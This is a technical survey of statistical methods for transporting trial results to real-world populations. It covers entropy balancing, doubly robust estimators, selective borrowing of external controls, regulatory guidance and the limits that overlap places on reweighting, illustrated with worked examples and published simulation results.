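Burman, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* that the true density ratio balances every function of the covariates, while calibrating to a finite list of functions only constrains the weights to balance those on the list. Their method lengthens the list as the sample grows. It starts from optimal transport, which pairs up the two samples according to how far apart their covariates are. They show that the usual regularized form of transport has a bias that more data cannot remove, and they remove it by adding calibration equations.

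Hainmueller advises balancing at least the means of all the covariates that could bias the comparison, and adding variances and interactions where they might matter. But every addition moves the weights further from equality. Devaud and Tillé warn survey statisticians against calibrating on too many variables "for aesthetic reasons", and recommend judging calibration by the precision and robustness of the resulting estimates.

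Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving trial generalizability using observational studies*, offer a rule for shortening the list of covariates to balance. They compare three sets: covariates that predict the outcome, covariates that predict both the outcome and trial participation, and the second set plus covariates that affect only participation. When the sample from the target is much larger than the trial, the best achievable precision is highest with the first set and lowest with the third. They therefore fit an outcome model to the trial data, with a penalty that drops weak predictors, and balance only the remaining terms, including squares and products of covariates. This uses the outcomes to choose the weights, which Hainmueller's procedure avoids.

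Another way to limit the loss of effective sample size is to accept approximate balance. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) describes a form of entropy balancing in which each weighted average only has to be within a chosen tolerance of its target. The weights keep their exponential form, and the tolerance acts as a penalty that shrinks the coefficients toward zero. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the three-value example, the weighted mean is 0.9, and the effective sample size is about 94 instead of 87. For the outcome that rises from 10% to 30% to 50%, the estimate is 28% instead of 30%. Whether the larger effective sample size justifies the change in the estimate depends on how steeply the outcome changes with the covariate, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

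### Working from published averages

The dual equation uses only the target's averages, not its individual records. This is useful to a drug company that has patient records from its own trial but only a published article about a competitor's. In a *matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, the company weights its own patients until their mean age, share of women and other average characteristics equal those in the article, then compares its weighted outcome with the published one. Cheng, Ayyagari and Signorovitch (2019), in *The Statistical Performance of Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons*, note that this is the same calculation as entropy balancing when a logistic model describes which trial a patient belongs to.

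The target has to be the competitor's population, because the company can't reweight patients whose records it doesn't have. Two companies comparing the same drugs can therefore reach conflicting answers. The comparison assumes that patients with the same covariates would have done equally well on the company's drug in either trial. If both trials tested a common control treatment, the analyst can instead assume that the drug's effect relative to that control is the same in both trials for patients with the same covariates. Balancing only the effect modifiers may then be enough. Cheng and colleagues caution that this second assumption is not necessarily weaker than the first.

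Another method, called *simulated treatment comparison*, fits an outcome model to the company's patients and plugs in the competitor's average covariates. The estimate is biased when the model is nonlinear. Suppose the risk doubles with each step of $X$, from 5% to 10% to 20%, and the target is split evenly among the three values. The target's average risk is 11.7%, but plugging in the mean of $X$, which is 1, gives 10%. The entropy balancing weights from the example also give 11.7%, because they produce a distribution close to the target's.

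Published averages restrict what the analyst can balance. Articles often report standard deviations, which allow the analyst to match squares as well as means, but they seldom report how covariates vary together. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, simulated the consequences. The analyst knew the target means of three covariates and of one square, and the outcome depended strongly on the product of two covariates. When the log density ratio was linear in the four known quantities, entropy balancing had almost no bias. When the ratio also depended on the product, these were the results for a continuous outcome in the harder of two such settings:

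| Source / target records | Bias, unweighted | Bias, entropy balancing | Coverage of its 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 250 | −0.347 | −0.116 | 84% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | −0.344 | −0.113 | 66% |

Weighting removed about two-thirds of the bias. More data did not remove the rest, but it narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so they missed the true value more often.

Sheng and colleagues' alternative separates the model of the density ratio from the list of balanced averages. The analyst can include a product of covariates in the model even if nobody published its average, as long as there are at least as many equations as coefficients. With the correct model, the bias in the larger sample was essentially zero and the intervals covered the truth 95% of the time. With a wrong model, the method did about as well as entropy balancing.

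They also tested both methods on real patient records with known outcomes. The source was 3,140 US breast cancer patients diagnosed in 2010 and recorded with a median household income above $75,000. The target was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015 with a median household income below $40,000. Entropy balancing on six covariates and the square of tumor size moved estimated mortality over the first two years toward the true figures but left a gap. The researchers then tried adding an interaction between tumor size and one of three other covariates. A specification test rejected two of these interactions, and the third, between tumor size and age, brought the estimates close to the true figures.

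This is encouraging, but the test was limited. The analysts had eight equations and seven coefficients, so only one equation was left to check the model. The gap could also have come from a conditional shift, such as poorer access to care or treatments that changed between 2010 and 2015, and the interaction may have offset it by chance.

### Adding an outcome model

An analyst who has individual covariate records from the target can combine the weights with a fitted outcome model $\hat m(x)$:

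$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j\in T}\hat m(X_j)+\sum_{i\in S}p_i\,\{Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\}.$$

The first term is the model's average prediction in the target. The second is the weighted average of its residuals in the source, which estimates how far off that prediction is. Statisticians call this an augmented estimator.

To see why it is *doubly robust*, suppose that with unlimited data the fitted model settles at $\bar m$ and the weights, rescaled to average 1, settle at $\bar w$. The true values are $m$ and $w$. Under covariate shift and overlap, the target average of $\bar m$ is $\mathbb{E}_S[w\bar m]$ and the true answer is $\mathbb{E}_S[wm]$, so the remaining error is

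$$\mathbb{E}_S[w\bar m]+\mathbb{E}_S[\bar w(m-\bar m)]-\mathbb{E}_S[wm]=\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\bar w-w)(m-\bar m)\big].$$

The error is an average of products, each multiplying an error in the weights by an error in the outcome model, so it is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the product of their errors is smaller than either one. Analysts can therefore use flexible methods whose errors shrink slowly as the sample grows. If each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than the usual sampling error, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$.

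In the case where every target member has $X=1$ and the outcome occurs only there, the weights are wrong, but an outcome model with a separate level for each value of $X$ gives 100%. A model linear in $X$ leaves the estimate at 32%, because its average prediction is the same in the target and the weighted source and the two terms containing $\hat m$ therefore cancel. An outcome model changes an entropy balancing estimate only if it includes a term that the weights did not balance.

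Lee and colleagues measured the gain in a simulation that extended the result of a trial of about 440 patients to a population represented by a sample of 2,000. The true treatment effect was 27.4, and one covariate strongly influenced participation without affecting the outcome. In some versions, they generated the data from transformed covariates that the analyst never saw, so the participation model, the outcome model or both were wrong. The table gives the bias over 1,000 repetitions, with the standard error in parentheses.

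| Estimator | Both models right | Participation model wrong | Outcome model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted trial | −9.62 (2.77) | 3.77 (2.54) | 20.53 (2.52) | 5.88 (2.51) |
| Logistic weights | −2.05 (9.66) | 1.91 (11.50) | 6.08 (11.44) | −0.07 (12.96) |
| Calibration weights | 0.56 (11.25) | 0.21 (12.48) | 0.87 (11.22) | −1.05 (12.48) |
| Augmented | 0.03 (0.68) | 0.03 (0.70) | −0.15 (3.59) | −1.40 (3.98) |
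| Augmented, with squares and products of outcome predictors | 0.03 (0.67) | 0.03 (0.70) | −0.04 (0.88) | −0.02 (0.85) |

Calibration alone removed nearly all of the bias when both models were right, but its estimates were so noisy that their mean squared error was 127, compared with 100 for the unweighted trial. Much of the noise arose because the weights balanced only the trial as a whole. The treated and control arms could still differ from each other by chance, and large weights magnified those differences. When Lee and colleagues balanced each arm separately against the target, the standard error fell from 11.25 to 0.70, about the same as for the augmented estimator.

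The last row's success when both models were wrong came from the squares and products, which let the analyst approximate the hidden covariates, and not from double robustness. Two of the three hidden covariates that determined the outcome were exactly quadratic. Real outcomes may be harder to approximate this way.

The same researchers applied these estimators to CALGB 9633, the lung cancer trial of chemotherapy after surgery. They took the registry patients as the target population and estimated how chemotherapy would change those patients' risk of recurrence within three years. The trial's 319 patients averaged 61 years old and were 64% male, while the 15,379 registry patients averaged 68 and were 55% male.

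| Estimator | Change in recurrence risk (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted trial | −8.3 | −16.3 to −1.8 |
| Logistic weights | −8.8 | −21.1 to 1.9 |
| Calibration weights | −10.5 | −22.1 to 0.0 |
| Augmented, trial outcomes only | −12.2 | −23.7 to 5.4 |
| Augmented, trial and registry outcomes | −17.2 | −35.7 to −5.0 |

(Both augmented rows use squares and products of the outcome predictors.)

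Lee and colleagues conclude that chemotherapy helps the wider population more than it helped the trial's patients, but the evidence is weak because the intervals overlap heavily. Augmentation gave a less precise estimate than calibration alone, the opposite of the simulation result, perhaps because the four covariates (sex, age, tumor type and tumor size) predict recurrence poorly.

Only the last estimate is both adjusted for the wider population and clearly different from zero, but it needs an extra assumption. Registry patients did not receive chemotherapy at random, so the analysis must assume that treated and untreated patients with the same four covariates were otherwise comparable to those in the trial. A test of whether outcomes followed the same model in the trial and the registry gave a p-value of 0.09, which is little reassurance. Doctors may have offered chemotherapy mainly to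 fitter patients, and the registry has no performance scores to correct for this.

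## Adding external controls to a randomized trial

The last estimate for CALGB 9633 required assuming that patients with the same covariates and treatment fare equally well in the trial and the registry. When a trial has its own randomized control group, the analyst can check this assumption for untreated patients. If external controls do worse than the trial's own (concurrent) controls at the same covariate values, something unrecorded must differ between them. Gao and colleagues trace the idea of combining the two kinds of controls to a 1976 paper by Pocock. Their method uses weights to correct for covariate differences, then uses the concurrent controls to decide which external patients to keep.

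### The data and the compatibility assumption

The trial assigns each patient to the new treatment with a known probability $\pi$. The external sample contains only patients who received the control treatment. The estimand is the average treatment effect in the trial population.

Gao and colleagues assume that external and concurrent controls with the same covariate values have the same average outcome. This compatibility assumption is the stability assumption applied to controls. They also need every kind of patient in the external sample to have some chance of appearing in the trial, which is the reverse of the usual overlap condition. Trial patients don't all need external counterparts, because the concurrent controls already represent those without one.

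The analyst then weights the external patients by entropy balancing, scaling the weights to estimate $q(x)$, the number of trial patients per external patient at covariates $x$.

### Combining the two control groups

Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_0(x)$ be the average outcomes of trial patients with covariates $x$ under the new treatment and the control treatment. Let $A_i$ be 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, and let $n_T$ be the number of trial patients. The combined estimate is

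$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i\in\text{trial}}\left[\hat m_1(X_i)-\hat m_0(X_i)+\frac{A_i\{Y_i-\hat m_1(X_i)\}}{\pi}\right]-\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j\in\text{all controls}}v_j\,\{Y_j-\hat m_0(X_j)\}.$$

The first sum predicts each trial patient's treatment effect and corrects the prediction with the treated patients' residuals. The second sum corrects the predictions for the control treatment, using residuals from both control groups. The weights in that sum are

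$$v_j=\frac{q}{q(1-\pi)+r}\ \text{ for a concurrent control},\qquad v_j=\frac{r\,q}{q(1-\pi)+r}\ \text{ for an external one},$$

where $r$ is the variance of concurrent controls' outcomes at given covariates divided by the variance of external controls' outcomes. The noisier the external outcomes, the less they count.

Suppose 20 trial patients share the same covariates, 15 treated and 5 controls, and the external sample also has 20 patients with those covariates. Then $\pi$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 1.

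| External outcomes | Weight per concurrent control | Weight per external control | External share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally variable ($r=1$) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Four times the variance ($r=0.25$) | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Not used ($r=0$) | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The weights add up to 20 in every row, the number of trial patients they stand for.

The last row is the trial-only estimate. When $r$ is zero, $q$ cancels and each concurrent control gets a weight of $1/(1-\pi)$, which the randomization fixed in advance. The estimate is therefore consistent even if the outcome model is wrong and the external patients are nothing like the trial's. Borrowing external controls can make the estimate more precise, but isn't needed for a valid one.

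The combined estimator is doubly robust, and a wrong value of $r$ only reduces its precision, but both properties depend on the compatibility assumption. If external patients score 5 points lower than concurrent controls with the same covariates, the estimated control average in the first row of the table is 4 points too low. If higher scores are better, the treatment then looks 4 points better than it is.

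### Choosing which external patients to keep

Some earlier methods test whether the external controls are compatible as a group and discard them all if they fail. Gao and colleagues try to keep the compatible ones. They fit one outcome model to the external patients and another to the concurrent controls, then estimate each external patient's bias $\hat b_j$ as the difference between the two models' predictions at that patient's covariates. A patient's own outcome affects $\hat b_j$ only through the fitted external model, so the method removes kinds of patients, such as the over-75s, rather than individuals who happened to do badly.

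Nearly all of these estimates will differ from zero, if only by chance. The second step uses the adaptive lasso, a penalized regression method, to set the small ones to exactly zero:

$$\min_b\ (\hat b-b)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat b-b)+\lambda\sum_j\frac{|b_j|}{|\hat b_j|^{\nu}}.$$

The first term keeps the revised biases $b$ close to the estimates, and holds them closer when the estimates are precise ($\hat\Sigma$ is their estimated variance matrix). The second term penalizes every nonzero bias, and does so more heavily when the original estimate was small. Cross-validation sets $\lambda$ and $\nu$.

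For a single bias with standard error $s$ and $\nu=1$, the solution is zero whenever $|\hat b|\le s\sqrt{\lambda/2}$. With $\lambda=8$, the cutoff is two standard errors. If $s$ is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4, so the method treats an estimated bias of 0.3 as zero and keeps that patient, but excludes a patient with an estimated bias of 0.6. If the trial has few concurrent controls, so that $s$ is 0.4, the cutoff rises to 0.8 and both patients stay.

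The third step keeps only external patients whose revised bias is zero. If there are more than needed to make the control group as large as the treated group, the analyst matches on the estimated probability of being in the trial and keeps the closest matches. The analyst then runs the combined estimator on the remaining patients, adjusting the weights for those removed.

Gao and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this procedure keeps exactly the compatible patients and that the usual confidence intervals are valid. The proof requires every nonzero bias to be large compared with the error in estimating it. A trial with few controls may not meet this condition.

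### Small biases are hard to detect

Their simulations imitate a cancer trial and a cohort from Flatiron Health, a company that compiles oncology records. Each simulated trial has 200 treated patients and between 20 and 100 concurrent controls, with 3,000 external patients available. They ran each setting 1,000 times, with and without a hidden difference between the two sources.

With no hidden difference, borrowing from all the external patients was the most precise method. Selective borrowing was less precise because it wrongly excluded some of them, but it still had less variance and more power than the trial alone. With a hidden difference, full borrowing was biased, had too many false positives and had low power. Selective borrowing had a smaller mean squared error than the trial alone, but its false positive rate was slightly too high when there were few concurrent controls. When the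 linear outcome model was also wrong, using it to select patients could fail to improve power. Selecting them with gradient boosting, a flexible machine-learning method, worked better.

In these simulations, the hidden difference shifted the outcomes of all the external patients, so an ideal method would have borrowed essentially none of them. Selective borrowing reduced the mean squared error by keeping patients whose bias it couldn't detect.

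A cruder example shows how adding external controls can reduce an estimate's typical error but increase false positives. Suppose a trial has 200 treated patients, 20 concurrent controls and a treatment with no effect. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and external patients score 0.2 higher for reasons nobody recorded. A standard test comparing 3,000 external patients with the 20 concurrent controls would detect the difference only about one time in seven. If the analyst adds 180 external patients to the control group with equal weights, the typical error of the estimated effect falls from 0.23 to 0.21. But the false positive rate rises from 5% to 44%, because the estimate is now precise and centered on the wrong value. The false positive problem in Gao and colleagues' simulations was much milder but had a similar cause. They note that their intervals don't account for errors in selecting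 patients, and leave that to future work.

### Insulin and Alzheimer's trials

The first application compares two long-acting insulins for type 1 diabetes. The IMAGINE-1 trial gave basal insulin lispro to 286 patients and insulin glargine to 153. Gao and colleagues added 444 glargine patients from another trial, IMAGINE-3. The outcome was the percentage-point change in hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, after 52 weeks.

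IMAGINE-1 alone gave an effect of −0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.11. Full borrowing gave a narrower interval, from −0.33 to −0.11. Selective borrowing gave intervals from −0.37 to −0.08 with linear models and from −0.39 to −0.12 with boosting. Gao and colleagues describe both as narrower than the trial-only interval, but the linear one is slightly wider. With 153 concurrent controls in the trial, selective borrowing added almost no precision.

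Selective borrowing helped more when they drew smaller control groups at random from the 153 controls. The trial-only analysis needed more than 25 controls for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction larger than 0.1, while selective borrowing needed 15. These figures don't measure how often the method finds an effect that isn't there.

The second application is a harder test because the external patients come from ordinary care. EXPEDITION2 was a trial of solanezumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. It included 316 European patients with mild disease, 154 on solanezumab and 162 on placebo. The external controls were 578 patients from GERAS-EU, an observational study in France, Germany and the UK. These patients were on average about five years older than the trial's patients. The table shows estimated effects over 18 months with 95% intervals.

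| Outcome | Trial only | Full borrowing | Selective borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition (lower is better) | −2.74 (−5.71 to 0.23) | −0.19 (−2.54 to 2.17) | −2.74 (−5.28 to −0.20) |
| Daily activities (higher is better) | 1.71 (−1.58 to 5.01) | −8.57 (−11.38 to −5.77) | 1.71 (−1.27 to 4.69) |
| Psychiatric symptoms (lower is better) | −2.35 (−5.78 to 1.08) | −3.50 (−6.26 to −0.73) | −2.35 (−5.12 to 0.42) |
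| Quality of life (higher is better) | 0.94 (−3.74 to 5.63) | −0.41 (−4.31 to 3.49) | 0.94 (−3.16 to 5.04) |

With full borrowing, solanezumab appears to seriously harm daily functioning and improve psychiatric symptoms, and both effects are statistically significant. The trial alone supports neither conclusion. Because full borrowing already balances the recorded covariates and adds an outcome model, an unrecorded difference between the studies is a likely explanation for the result on daily functioning.

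Selective borrowing avoids these errors and makes the effect on cognition statistically significant, but that result deserves caution. All four selective estimates equal the trial-only estimates to two decimal places, which is hard to explain if the external outcomes contributed to them. For cognition, the standard error fell from 1.52 to 1.30, and adding enough data to reduce it that much would typically move the estimate by about 0.8 points. Cognition is also only one of four outcomes, and the interval for its effect barely excludes zero.

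### Trials with no controls of their own

A single-arm trial is the same design with $\pi=1$. The weight on each external patient becomes $q$ for any value of $r$, so the external patients supply the whole control average. Setting $r$ to zero is no longer a valid fallback, because the trial has no controls. Selective borrowing is also impossible, because estimating each patient's bias requires a model of the trial's control outcomes.

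The analyst of a single-arm trial therefore has to rely on assumptions that a hybrid trial could partly check. In *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators*, Campbell and Remiro-Azócar (2025) include among these assumptions stable outcomes, overlap, and that joining a trial does not itself affect outcomes. Doubly robust estimators need these assumptions too, so they do not protect against a missing covariate.

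If EXPEDITION2 had enrolled no placebo patients, an analyst using GERAS-EU would probably have estimated even greater harm to daily functioning than full borrowing did, and would have had no concurrent controls to check the estimate against. According to Campbell and Remiro-Azócar, regulators have approved drugs on single-arm evidence mainly when the disease follows a predictable course, doctors can measure the outcome precisely, and the expected effect is large. Bias is less likely to account for all of a large effect.

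### Two cohorts from the same study

Hidden differences can arise even within one research program. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has followed successive groups of volunteers in North America since the 2000s. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, compared an earlier cohort of 337 people with a later one of 376, all of whom had mild cognitive impairment at the start. Within about two years, 37.7% of the earlier cohort and 17.0% of the later one had developed dementia. ADNI was not testing a treatment, so this is a comparison of risks.

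The researchers fitted a model to the earlier cohort, using eight covariates including age, a genetic risk factor and scores on cognitive tests. They then applied it to later patients whose outcomes they had set aside. The model ranked these patients by risk as well as a model fitted to the later cohort did, but it predicted an average risk of 24.8% when the observed rate was 16.8%.

Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that differences in the covariates explain more of the gap between the cohorts than the changed relationship between covariates and outcomes, which they describe as the main problem. Averaging the earlier cohort's predictions over the later patients' covariates closes about 13 of the 21 points between the cohorts. The covariates don't explain the other 8 points, some of which could come from errors in the model. The remaining gap is still serious, because an analyst who balanced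 these covariates would overstate the later cohort's risk by nearly half.

Concurrent patients can reveal such a gap only if there are enough of them. With 376, the standard error of the observed rate is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points is obvious. With 20, the standard error would be about 8 points, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

Huang and colleagues propose training a neural network on simulated pairs of cohorts to estimate the later cohort's risk. Its estimate was −1.60 on the log-odds scale, close to the observed −1.58. But they had drawn the simulated risks uniformly between −3 and 0 on that scale, a distribution with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The estimate's standard deviation was 0.86, so the network had learned almost nothing beyond its starting assumptions. Its 95% interval corresponds to risks between 4% and 53%, while the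 later cohort's own data give roughly 13% to 21%.

### The regulators' positions

FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), a draft guidance for drug companies, contains examples of all five concerns that Gao and colleagues list.

| Concern | Example from the draft | Can weights correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The groups differ in age or severity of disease | Yes, for recorded covariates with overlap |
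| Unmeasured confounding | Smoking history or performance status is missing from the records | No |
| Timing | Genetic tests now detect a disease earlier, so past patients died sooner after diagnosis | No |
| Data quality | Clinics put patients who drink the same amount in different categories | No, they balance the recorded categories |
| Outcome validity | Clinics scan tumors at irregular intervals and may not measure them formally | No |

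The timing of the comparison also depends on when follow-up starts. Suppose it starts when an earlier therapy fails, and the treated group includes only people who went on to receive the new drug. Everyone in that group survived the wait for the drug, but the external group includes people who died during the same period, so the drug looks better than it is. Choosing equivalent starting dates for the two groups fixes this.

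In a hybrid trial, each of these problems can appear as a difference between external and concurrent controls. Gao and colleagues simulated problems of timing, covariate measurement and outcome measurement one at a time. In each case, selective borrowing limited the mean squared error and improved power.

FDA doesn't recommend a particular statistical method in its guidance, which it still listed as a draft in March 2026. It asks companies to choose the external controls and the analysis before the trial begins, and to check whether the groups are similar after weighting, for example by comparing differences in covariate averages with a threshold. Marketing applications must include patient-level data for both groups. FDA considers external controls more convincing when the expected effect is large, and warns that in many situations they are unlikely to provide credible evidence that a drug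 works.

The draft explicitly excludes trials that use external patients to supplement a randomized control group, which is Gao and colleagues' design. FDA addresses borrowing in a separate draft from January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*. The examples in that draft include adding external controls to a concurrent control group, according to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026).

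Bayesian analysts often borrow from external data using a *power prior*, which raises the external data's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the analysis ignores the external patients, at 1 it pools them fully, and at 0.5 each counts as about half a patient. Huang and colleagues point out that this discount doesn't distinguish differences in the mix of covariates from differences in outcomes among patients with the same covariates.

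The Bayesian draft is also relevant to the false positive problem. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that strict control of the false positive rate removes essentially all the power that borrowing adds. Cytel's *FDA's Bayesian Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, quotes FDA as accepting that calibrating to this rate "may not be applicable or appropriate" when a trial borrows external information. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), FDA still expects safeguards on the borrowing and an advance study of how the design would perform. The draft doesn't directly cover selective borrowing because it isn't a Bayesian method, but selective borrowing involves the same tradeoff between power and false positives.

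The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has no specific guidance on external controls yet. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), adopted on May 21, schedules a first draft of the reflection paper for discussion in the last quarter of 2026 and final adoption by the second quarter of 2027. At an EMA workshop in November 2025, participants broadly agreed that external controls can support regulatory decisions but can't replace randomized evidence. Several questioned whether P values still mean much when confounding is uncertain. Their views are not EMA's official position.

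The planned European paper will also leave out hybrid trials. EMA considers them fundamentally different because the company can randomize some patients to the control treatment. EMA plans to cover them in other documents still under development.

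## What happens when the populations do not overlap

A hybrid trial can use its randomized controls to fill gaps in the source, but most uses of reweighting have no such controls. Reweighting only changes how much each existing record counts, so if the target includes a kind of case that the source lacks, the weighted average leaves it out.

### Impossible cases and missing cases

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two kinds of failure. In a *structural* failure, the source can never contain a certain kind of case, so even unlimited data from it would leave the target average undetermined. For example, a trial that bars patients over 75 will have none, however long it recruits. In a *practical* failure, such cases could appear in the source but are so rare that the sample has few or none. The target average is then hard to estimate, though still determined in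 principle.

The same data can arise whether a group is missing from the source population or only missing from the sample by chance. Zivich and colleagues give an example with 246 people, some treated and some not, divided into four groups by two yes/no covariates. To estimate how everyone would fare without treatment, an analyst uses the untreated people as the source and all 246 as the target. In one group, all 15 people took the treatment. Perhaps such people always take it, or perhaps each had a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case a sample of 15 would still contain no untreated person 86% of the time.

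The analyst has to know how the data arose to tell the two apart. Written rules sometimes settle the matter. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of guidelines that generally exclude stroke patients from clot-dissolving treatment if they arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke. Penicillin allergy is a less clear case. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, so the probability of treatment isn't zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count the lack of overlap as structural.

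Collecting more data can fix a practical failure if the covariates have only a few categories. With a continuous covariate such as exact age, gaps always remain, and the analyst needs a model that uses similar records to fill them. In the 246-person example, a logistic regression without an interaction between the covariates gives the empty group a usable probability of going untreated. Whether a random forest (a flexible machine-learning method) does the same depends on the minimum size the analyst sets for each final group. With a minimum of 10 people, its estimates are similar to the regression's, but with a minimum of five it can estimate a probability of zero, and the weights then require division by zero.

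Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, divide the target into people the study could not include, people it underrepresents, and people it represents well. They show that the lowest achievable variance grows without limit as the chance of participation approaches zero. The data contain no natural cutoff for underrepresentation, so Lu and Basu suggest first deciding what share of the target to keep as well represented.

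### Which covariates have to overlap

A lack of overlap on a recorded covariate does not always cause bias. If all of a trial's patients live in Ohio and all the registry patients live in Texas, state of residence separates the two groups. This causes no bias if patients with the same age and disease fare equally well in both states. The populations need to overlap only on a set of covariates sufficient for stable outcomes.

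*Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019) calls a set of covariates a *separating set* if adjusting for it is enough to generalize a treatment effect from the study to the target population. The covariates that determine who enters the study form one such set, and so do the covariates that determine how the effect varies. An analyst who knows both sets can use the one with better overlap between the study and the target population.

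Populations can also fail to overlap when their recorded covariates overlap well. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) discusses an experiment in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults who had applied for them. Weighting the 2,005 participants to resemble a survey of the region's population on covariates such as age, gender, education and assets reduced the estimated effect from 337 extra hours of vocational training to 207. But everyone in the experiment had the initiative to complete an application, and many people in the region may lack it. Measuring initiative would reveal this gap, but the experiment would still have no results for people who would never apply.

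If a share $p$ of the target has no counterpart in the source, the resulting error in the average effect is

$$\tau_{\text{represented}}-\tau=p\,(\tau_{\text{represented}}-\tau_{\text{omitted}}).$$

Huang's version expresses the difference between the two groups on a standardized scale, so an analyst can compare it with differences between observed subgroups. Suppose 40% of the region's young adults would never have applied, and a grant would not change how much they train. The average effect is then 124 hours instead of 207. For the average to be zero, grants would have to reduce these people's training by about 310 hours each. That is implausible because the experiment's control group trained for only about 40 hours. The conclusion that grants increase training is therefore fairly robust to this gap, although the estimated size of the increase depends on it.

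### The covariate dilemma

Recording more covariates usually makes stable outcomes more plausible, because fewer differences between the populations remain hidden. It also makes overlap less plausible, because the covariates together better predict which population a record came from. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this tension for comparisons of treated and untreated people. More covariates do not always make stable outcomes more plausible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions M-bias, in which adjusting for a covariate introduces bias.

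An example from Maia Polo and Vicente shows how quickly overlap can deteriorate. Each of $d$ independent covariates has a normal distribution with variance 1 in both populations, and its mean is $\lambda$ higher in the target. The importance weight for one covariate is $\exp(\lambda x-\lambda^2/2)$, and the source average of its square is $\exp(\lambda^2)$. With independent covariates these averages multiply, so the effective share of the sample is

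$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_S[w(X)^2]}=e^{-d\lambda^2}.$$

For a shift of half a standard deviation ($\lambda=0.5$), this is $e^{-0.25d}$. The last column shows how often the best possible classifier could tell which population a record came from, if both were equally common.

| Covariates | Effective share | Effective records per 1,000 | Best guess of origin correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 779 | 60% |
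| 5 | 29% | 287 | 71% |
| 10 | 8% | 82 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 7 | 87% |

The populations here overlap in principle, because a normal distribution gives every range of values some chance of appearing. With 20 covariates, even the best classifier would assign about one record in eight to the wrong population, yet after reweighting, 1,000 source records provide only about as much information as seven records from the target population.

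D'Amour and colleagues prove a more general limit. Many modern estimators need *strict overlap*, meaning every record has at least some minimum probability, say 10%, of belonging to each group. For two equally common groups described by independent yes/no covariates, their bound implies that the groups' proportions of yes values can differ by at most 13 percentage points on average with 100 covariates, and by about 4 points with 1,000. With many covariates, strict overlap therefore requires the groups to be nearly balanced already. An analyst who only wants to carry source outcomes to the target needs just half of the condition, a maximum probability of belonging to the target. The researchers note that many of their results can be adapted to such cases.

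The limit is much weaker when the covariates are highly correlated, because each new one adds little information about which population a record came from. It also matters less when only a few covariates determine which population a record belongs to. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the limit is a property of the populations themselves and holds at any sample size.

Adjusting for fewer covariates without losing stability resolves the dilemma. In Maia Polo and Vicente's example, the outcome depends only on the first covariate. Weighting on that covariate alone would keep 78% of the sample, no matter how many others the analyst recorded.

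They also tested this idea on 10 real datasets, comparing weights based on all the covariates with weights based on a subset chosen to predict the outcome. The weights based on the subset gave lower prediction errors, and often beat even the true weights based on all the covariates. But the test favored selection, because the researchers had added pure noise covariates to most of the datasets and kept only the trials in which the difference between populations did the most damage. They warn that reducing the number of covariates can discard one that stability depends on.

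### How many records the source needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, relate the necessary sample size to the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* of the target from the source, which is the average log weight among target records:

$$D(T\,\|\,S)=\mathbb{E}_T[\log w(X)].$$

The divergence is zero when the populations have the same mix of covariates, and it grows as typical target records become rarer in the source. If the log weights of target records cluster around their average, $D(T\,\|\,S)$, an accurate estimate requires roughly $\exp\{D(T\,\|\,S)\}$ source records. The estimate is reliable with many more records than that, but with many fewer it will probably be badly wrong for some outcomes, though not all. An outcome unrelated to the covariates, for example, needs no weighting.

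In the normal example, each covariate adds 0.125 to the divergence and so multiplies the required sample by about 1.13. The required sample is about 12 records for 20 covariates, 520 for 50 and 270,000 for 100. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. With 100 covariates, the log weights have a standard deviation of 5, and an increase of that size in the exponent multiplies the required sample by about 150.

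The effective sample size gives a more pessimistic estimate of about 70 billion source records per effective record with 100 covariates. The variance behind that figure comes mostly from enormous weights that almost never occur. Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that this variance can greatly overstate the sample an analyst needs.

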